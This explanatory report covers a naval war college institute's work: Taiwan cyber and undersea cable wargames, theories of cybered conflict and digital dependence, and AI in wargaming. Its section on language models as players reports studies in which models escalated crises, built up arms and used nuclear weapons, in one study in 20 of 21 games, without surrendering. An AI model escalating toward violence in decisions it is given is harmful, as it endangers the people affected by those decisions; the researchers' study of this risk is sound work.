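Taiwan starts from a weaker position than Ukraine did. Ukraine has long land borders. Vogt told Nelson in Dark Reading's *War Game Pits China Against Taiwan in All-Out Cyberwar* that Ukraine also had more varied mobile providers and a more distributed power supply when Russia invaded. In January 2025, Taiwan relied on 16 undersea cables, and it imports nearly all its energy. The government had started to buy satellite capacity from OneWeb. Kollars told Thomson of The Register that Taiwan considered the company safe because the British government holds a special share that prevents a Chinese takeover.

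Kollars and Vogt took the game to Black Hat and DEF CON, two security conferences in Las Vegas, in August 2024. Teams of security and infrastructure specialists had three hours to look for weaknesses in Taiwan's infrastructure and suggest what the island could do about them before the scenario's date, 6 August 2030. They dealt first with a cyberattack, then with an attack that also included military strikes and sabotage. One session was private, and players could remain anonymous. The other was on the open floor of DEF CON, where, Kollars said, the detail of the maps and the number of people photographing them terrified some of her Navy colleagues.

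An official from Taiwan's digital ministry watched and invited the designers to Taipei. In April 2025, visitors to CYBERSEC, a security conference there, could play a shorter version, *Digital Blockade-Lite*, in 30 to 45 minutes. According to the conference website, an attacking and a defending team each make a plan and record their actions on a board, adjudication decides which actions succeed, and the teams then revise their plans.

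The Las Vegas players produced 65 recommendations. Although they were at hackers' conferences, only about 10 per cent of their ideas concerned cybersecurity in the narrow sense. About 70 per cent were investments in communications, power, storage and backups, and 20 per cent dealt with recovery, for instance by stockpiling spare parts. The most popular ideas were cheap, such as linking phones directly by Bluetooth so that government messages could still spread if the mobile network failed. Vogt was most surprised by how much time the players spent on the civilian population. They wanted to train volunteers to run and repair equipment with no government around, which is close to what Kollars had found among soldiers.

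The players disagreed about where to put the equipment. Thomson reports three strategies:

- Taiwan could build its critical sites in clusters away from the exposed west coast. This would keep civilian areas safer, but the clusters might themselves come under attack.
- It could spread many small radio and mobile stations across the country, with local people trained to repair them and renewable energy to power them. This would be expensive, but it would give China too many targets.
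- It could hide satellite stations and stockpiles in the mountains, with a small group of trained civilians to look after them.

The choice between clusters and scattered stations resembles one Schneider describes for nuclear networks, where many small nodes are harder to disable but cost more. Some players proposed an extreme form of clustering, with the island's main chip factory, its Chinese antiquities, a nuclear plant and large populations all in one place, because they assumed China wouldn't dare to strike it. Kollars called this "a heck of a gamble". The proposal also appears to conflict with the laws of war, which forbid using civilians to shield military targets.

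The percentages show what a group of specialists thought of in three hours, not which measures would work or what Taiwan can afford. Players may have listed so many infrastructure projects partly because they didn't have to pay for them. The cheap ideas are the easiest to test; Taiwan could, for example, try a Bluetooth network in one city.

### Protecting the cables

Bluetooth can pass messages around a city, but it can't replace Taiwan's links to the rest of the world. *Toward Undersea Cable Resilience* (2026) notes that undersea cables carry up to 99 per cent of data between continents. The institute's next game, Digital Straits, was about defending these cables. More than 50 people took part in three games between January and March 2026. The scenario was again set in 2030 and covered nineteen cable systems.

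Taiwan kept at least some of its international links in all three games, but its outlying islands lost their connections in two. This matches recent experience fairly well. Three of the four cable disruptions Taiwan reported in the first two months of 2025 affected cables to the islands of Matsu and Penghu. A country with many international cables can reroute its traffic when one breaks, but a small island with only a few has far fewer alternative routes.

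The players had to weigh protecting the islands' cables against the risk of provoking China. Matsu lies just off the Chinese coast, and Penghu is in the strait. Patrols there might deter sabotage or protect a repair crew, but China could treat them as a military challenge and respond in kind. Holding back avoids a clash at sea, but it leaves the islanders cut off and may lead China to think it can isolate them without serious consequences.

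This choice is harder because sabotage is difficult to tell from accident. CNAS's *Thwarting Communications Blackout* (2026) counts 28 cable incidents that people caused around Taiwan between 2022 and 2025, only three of them suspected or confirmed sabotage. If Taiwan sent warships after every break, it would usually be responding to careless anchoring or fishing, but if it waited for proof of sabotage, the help might come too late.

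Three games are too few to estimate how likely either outcome is. Even if Taiwan lost all its international links in a third of such games, three games in a row without a total loss would happen about 30 per cent of the time. The designers had also scripted China's moves in advance. As in the nuclear crisis game, the players never faced a real reply, so they could worry about provoking China but not find out whether they had.

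Vogt and Kollars argue that China might hold back from cutting cables because doing so would reduce its own forces' ability to operate in the information sphere, as well as Taiwan's. Chinese military doctrine calls for control of information in a war. They also point to technical and geographic limits on a sabotage campaign, despite the many capabilities China could use in one. The argument from doctrine is plausible, and it applies best to a war in which China still wants to use the networks. A government that cared more about silencing Taiwan than about its own access might accept the loss. Because of the script, Digital Straits cannot show which of these China would put first.

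Allies could make the defence easier. On 11 March 2026 the institute held an undersea cable game at a conference in Honolulu. Judging by its date and designers, the game was probably one of the three. About 20 people from the US military, Japan's Self-Defense Forces and Australia's science and technology community took part. The U.S. Naval War College's *Cyber & Innovation Policy Institute Holds Multilateral Undersea Infrastructure Wargame* (2026) concludes that coordinated action in the region can make sabotage harder. That seems right, since more countries can watch more of the sea, but the announcement doesn't describe what the players did or how much coordination helped.

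### Data centre warfare

The college named the institute's research theme for 2027, "Data Center Warfare", in the same announcement. Data centres house the computers that store information and run online services, so a working cable is of little use if the data centre at the other end is down. Players in the Taiwan Digital Blockade had already had to cope with ransomware attacks on data centres, and they suggested spreading backups around the country.

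The institute has only outlined the theme so far. It plans to study the strategic consequences of treating data centres around the world as targets, and the weaknesses in their buildings and software. It also wants to learn how the United States and its allies can use this knowledge in their strategies and operations. The announcement does not specify whether that means protecting friendly data centres, attacking hostile ones or both.

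Little other information is available yet. Alongside the announcement, the college's website lists *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, an article published in The National Interest two weeks earlier. But the reports on the college's page for the institute include no game or study of data centres, and the institute has not said whether the companies that own them will take part in the research, as banks and power companies did in 2019.

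## How do its scholars expect digital dependence and AI to change war?

Chris Demchak, the institute's senior cyber scholar, expects conflict between digital societies to have no clear beginning. Banks, power companies and armies depend on the same networks, which foreign spies, soldiers and criminals can reach in peacetime. She calls this "cybered conflict". *Hacking the Next War* (The American Interest, 2012) defines it as struggles inside computer systems that "routinely spill out" of global networks and harm the rest of society. Hacking is only part of such a conflict. A government might steal a rival's industrial designs for years, hide malicious software in its power stations and switch it on only when troops cross the border.

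Demchak set out the theory in a 2011 book, *Wars of Disruption and Resilience*, and in an article with Peter Dombrowski the same year, seven years before the institute existed.

### Borders in cyberspace

Demchak and Dombrowski (2011), in *Rise of a Cybered Westphalian Age*, predict that states will divide cyberspace much as they once divided land. The title refers to the 1648 Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War and which they credit with starting the modern system of states. Before states had firm borders, raiders could cross a thinly governed frontier and take what they wanted. A government that could not keep them out risked losing the support of the people whose wealth was in danger. Demchak and Dombrowski think the early internet was such a frontier.

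The scholars treat Stuxnet as the turning point. This malicious program came to light in 2010 after damaging Iranian nuclear centrifuges. It spread partly on infected USB sticks, so keeping a plant off the internet no longer guaranteed its safety. Governments had already seen much online theft and vandalism, but now they knew that a program could wreck machinery from far away.

Online attackers can choose how large an organisation they need, how close to get to a target and how precisely to select it. Demchak and Dombrowski think online borders would reduce all three advantages. If filters stopped malicious traffic, attackers would have to send people or recruit agents inside the country, which costs more and gives the police more chances to notice. Borders would also make each government responsible for attacks from its territory. A government could no longer blame "patriotic hackers" and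 do nothing. It would have to stop an attack or let the victim do so, and if it refused, other states could presume it supported the attack.

The authors also argue that borders in cyberspace are practical. People built cyberspace and can rebuild it, and China was already sending its foreign traffic through three main gateways. Citizens are used to borders on land. Governments already use soldiers against foreign threats and police against domestic ones, but when the origin of an online attack is unknown, it is unclear which should act.

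They see a military cyber command as the clearest sign of a border in cyberspace, because a state that creates one is declaring that it has territory there to defend. U.S. Cyber Command began operating in 2010, and South Korea created its own command after a large cyberattack in July 2009. Sweden passed a law in 2008 that let the state monitor internet traffic in and out of the country.

The prediction has held up fairly well. Many more countries now have cyber commands, and Russia passed a law in 2019 to tighten state control over its part of the internet. But the prediction also included a formal agreement between states on their digital boundaries, and no such agreement exists.

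Stuxnet fits their argument poorly, since a filter on internet cables would not have stopped a USB stick. They could reply that borders are meant to force attackers into such slow and expensive operations, which few can manage. That is a good reason to expect borders to stop criminals and weaker states, but not the kind of attacker that made governments want borders.

### The case for an open internet

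Some technical readers disliked the whole idea. On a security mailing list, Ben Hawkes (2011) summarised the article's premise as "an open internet is doomed" and took the article as a sign of how poorly old strategic thought had adapted. The article *Cyber Rebellions* objects on more political grounds. It argues that openness is a strategic advantage for democracies, and that Western governments are giving it up because defence specialists have persuaded them that openness makes them vulnerable.

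Demchak and Dombrowski's own description of China shows why this objection is serious. China's filtering system, the Golden Shield, employed an estimated 40,000 internet police, who closed about 7,000 websites and arrested 3,500 people in 2009.

The scholars answer that the open internet did less for freedom than its admirers claim. The people who benefited most already lived in democracies with laws and standards of decent behaviour. Elsewhere, communities of hate and fraud grew at least as fast as generous ones, and open networks made it easier to steal technology. The scholars also argue that having a border doesn't require controlling everything inside it, so a democracy could block malicious code from abroad without policing what its citizens tell each other.

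Demchak was blunter in 2017 testimony published by USCC, the congressional commission on economic and security relations with China. She said the West's refusal to recognise national jurisdictions in cyberspace looked hypocritical and had weakened the influence of its values, while China could offer other governments a model that combined economic success with control of the internet.

Her answer is more convincing about what states will do than about what they should do. A machine that inspects traffic for malicious code can also search it for forbidden opinions if a later government changes what the machine looks for. Only laws and courts can prevent that, and the article barely discusses them. It reports that Green politicians in Germany, worried about concentrated data on citizens, had kept a new cybercrime centre from having a permanent staff to analyse the data together. The article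 describes such fears as historically justified but treats the resulting arrangement as a weakness.

### Resilience and allies

Borders cannot stop everything, so Demchak's book pairs disruption, stopping attacks before they do harm, with resilience, the ability to absorb a surprise and recover. Large technical systems fail in ways nobody can foresee, so a country that relies on disruption alone will eventually miss something. In her Strategic Studies Quarterly review, *Wars of Disruption and Resilience*, Capt. Julie Clements describes the book's main proposal, a "knowledge nexus" through which many institutions would share what they know about threats and responses. Monitoring would look for suspicious behaviour but keep it separate from people's identities.

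Demchak supports the argument with historical cases, from the Peloponnesian War to American actions in Guatemala and Vietnam. Clements agrees that the cases show disruption alone is not enough, but thinks their link to modern cyber conflict is weak. The criticism is fair, because the victim of a hack may not know that it has been attacked or by whom, while Florence could usually tell that an army was coming and that Milan had sent it.

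Systemic resilience applies the same idea to a whole society. A hospital may have generators and a bank may have backups, yet both can stop working if the telephone company they both rely on fails. Neither can fix this weakness alone, because each controls only its own systems. *Thinking Systemically About Security and Resilience in an Era of Cybered Conflict* describes cyberspace as an insecurely designed "substrate" beneath the international system and criticises states' piecemeal search for defences.

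Demchak thinks democracies should extend this cooperation to each other. In the 2011 article, she and Dombrowski argue that borders would limit how many countries an attacker could hit at once, which would leave allies free to help the victim. She later proposed a Cyber Operational Resilience Alliance, in which democracies would pool their defences, partly because China has about 1.4 billion people and no Western democracy alone can match its numbers of users and engineers.

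Pooling defences is difficult because allies must trust each other enough to reveal where they are weak. Demchak and Dombrowski expected some Europeans to want national borders in cyberspace partly as protection against American cyber operations that might harm them.

### Dependence and the temptation to strike first

Jacquelyn Schneider has focused on how digital dependence affects armed forces. She introduced the capability-vulnerability paradox in a 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security, before joining the institute, and developed it in a 2019 article, *The Capability/Vulnerability Paradox and Military Revolutions*.

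The paradox starts when satellites, sensors and data links help a navy find distant targets and hit them with few weapons. Because they work so well, the navy buys more of them and lets older skills decline, so fewer of its officers can navigate or coordinate a battle without them. Its enemy then sees that attacking the network could do more damage than attacking the ships. Such an attack would be most useful at the start of a war, before the navy had used its advantage. The navy's commanders can work this out too, and they may want to fire first while they can still see and communicate. Both sides then have a reason to start a war, even if neither wanted one.

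The danger comes more from dependence than from the technology itself. If the navy could fight reasonably well without satellites, an enemy would gain less by attacking the satellites, and the navy's own commanders would have less reason to hurry. Backups and practice at fighting without the network should therefore make war both less likely and easier to fight.

The institute's nuclear crisis game supports only half of the paradox. As the paradox predicts, some teams with a way into the enemy's nuclear command system became bolder. The paradox also predicts that vulnerable teams will be tempted to strike before they lose their weapons, but vulnerability mostly made teams cautious. In a 2026 *Texas National Security Review* podcast, *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, Schneider said she was "kind of baffled at first" by this restraint. Scholars of her school generally expect uncertainty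 to cause wars, but she now thinks the evidence suggests that deliberate escalation is the most likely path to nuclear use.

The game tested the paradox only indirectly, though. It concerned nuclear weapons, which leaders have very strong reasons not to use, while the paradox also covers aircraft and missiles, which they might use much more readily. In the game's second scenario, the neighbour had already invaded, so nobody could strike first. A better test would give two live teams conventional forces that relied on satellites and let either team start the war.

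Digital dependence also grew out of people's choices about which machines to buy. In *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, published after Schneider had moved to Stanford, she and Julia Macdonald ask why the United States built the unmanned weapons it did. They emphasise people's beliefs, especially that information technology would transform war and that machines should take risks in place of American troops. They also point to the identities of the armed services and to individual advocates who pushed a programme when a war or crisis gave them an opening. They reject the idea that technology or military need alone dictated these choices.

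This account fits well with Nina Kollars's work on soldiers' inventions, though it concerns the people who control budgets rather than the soldiers who weld the armour. It also complicates the paradox, because if a service buys drones partly because of what it believes about war, warning it that drones create dependence may not be enough to change its mind.

### What AI adds

Demchak applied her argument about size to AI. Her work on the subject includes a 2019 paper on the "four horsemen" of AI conflict: scale, speed, foreknowledge and strategic coherence. A country with scale has more data, people and machines to use. Speed lets it act before an opponent can respond, and foreknowledge lets it predict what the opponent will do. Coherence means that its government, companies and armed forces work towards the same goal. Demchak thinks China's size and central direction give it advantages that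 democracies can match only by working together, which is another reason for the alliance she proposes.

The argument about scale is easy to overstate, because very little of the data that a billion shoppers produce would help a navy predict what an enemy captain will do. Foreknowledge is also vulnerable to deception, since an opponent who knows what a system learns from can feed it false data. Demchak wrote about deception in AI conflict in a 2021 article. In 2022 she wrote about what designers of emerging technologies had failed to learn from cyberspace, whose designers built insecure systems first and tried to repair them later.

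Schneider worries about nuclear warning. She said on the podcast that AI can now combine data from many kinds of sensor in real time. During the Cold War, everyone knew what the few specialised warning satellites were for. But many of today's sensors also track ships or the weather, so an enemy may not realise that they help to warn of a nuclear attack. Combining the data also makes data centres, the institute's research theme for 2027, more important as targets.

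### Language models as players

People made the decisions in the institute's crisis, infrastructure and Taiwan games. Schneider helped study what happens when language models make them instead. She did this research while at Stanford, and the models it tested are now several generations old.

Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, including Schneider, reported the first of these studies in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They tested five models, among them GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis, and the researchers ran each combination of model and starting scenario ten times.

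All five models escalated at times, and their behaviour was hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the extra training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm was the most violent. The study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better.

Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues (2024), again with Schneider, filled that gap in *Human vs. Machine*. They ran a wargame about a fictional US-China crisis with 214 national security experts and had OpenAI's models make the same decisions. The models agreed with the experts on many choices but were more aggressive on some. When a model had to write out a team's discussion, its simulated players hardly disagreed. Telling the model that the players were all pacifists, or all sociopaths, made little difference. This weakens the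 case for replacing expensive experts with simulated ones, because disagreement within a team is part of what a wargame is meant to study.

The worry remains with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games, and no model surrendered, however badly it was losing. Human teams used nuclear weapons far less often in the institute's game, but the scenarios and available actions differed, so a proper comparison would require people and models to play the same game.

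Researchers still don't know why models escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a long border dispute, and the answer in their subtitle is "We Don't Know." A model might have learned aggression from its training data, or it might be following a script that seems to call for drama. Researchers could separate these causes by changing one element at a time, as the institute did with the handouts in its crisis game.

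Designers can also restrict what a model does. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an Arctic game in which AI played Russia against NATO. Each turn, the model had to weigh its goals against the risk of escalation and make one national decision, which could include several actions. Such rules may produce a more believable opponent, but they make it harder to tell how much of its caution comes from the model rather than the designers.

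Governments are more likely to use AI for advice than to let it launch nuclear weapons. Rautenbach (2025) argues in *Play to prevent* that using it for advice may still be dangerous, because people can trust a machine too readily or feel pressed to decide quickly. He cites unverified testimony from Israeli intelligence officers that people sometimes spent as little as 20 seconds checking a target selected by an AI system. He recommends experimental wargames in which some teams get AI advice and others don't. The crisis game would be easy to adapt for this, since its researchers already know how people play it without AI advice.

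### AI wargames in Newport

The college has begun to use AI in its own wargames, though parts of the college other than the institute do much of this work. Its largest wargame, Global 21, brought more than 700 participants to Newport for nine 20-hour days. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk (2026), in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, report that analysts fed game data to an Air Force system called MAGE and compared its findings with their own. They warn that such tools can have difficulty identifying which player decisions matter and connecting information from different sources. The new technology also required more computers, specialists and space.

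The U.S. Naval War College announced in June 2026 that two student officers in the Halsey Bravo research group had built classified AI software to compare possible military plans, spending more than 300 hours coding it. Halsey Bravo is separate from the institute's Gravely Group.

On 29 and 30 September 2026, the U.S. Naval War College hosted what it called the first conference on AI in analytical wargaming, meaning games played for research. The college also has a Wargaming Department, so the location alone doesn't show that the institute organized the conference.

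Demchak helped to organise a 31 July 2026 faculty conference on AI, for which 265 people had registered, according to the U.S. Naval War College. It was first planned as a small meeting where teachers could compare methods, but grew to include several talks on AI in wargaming.
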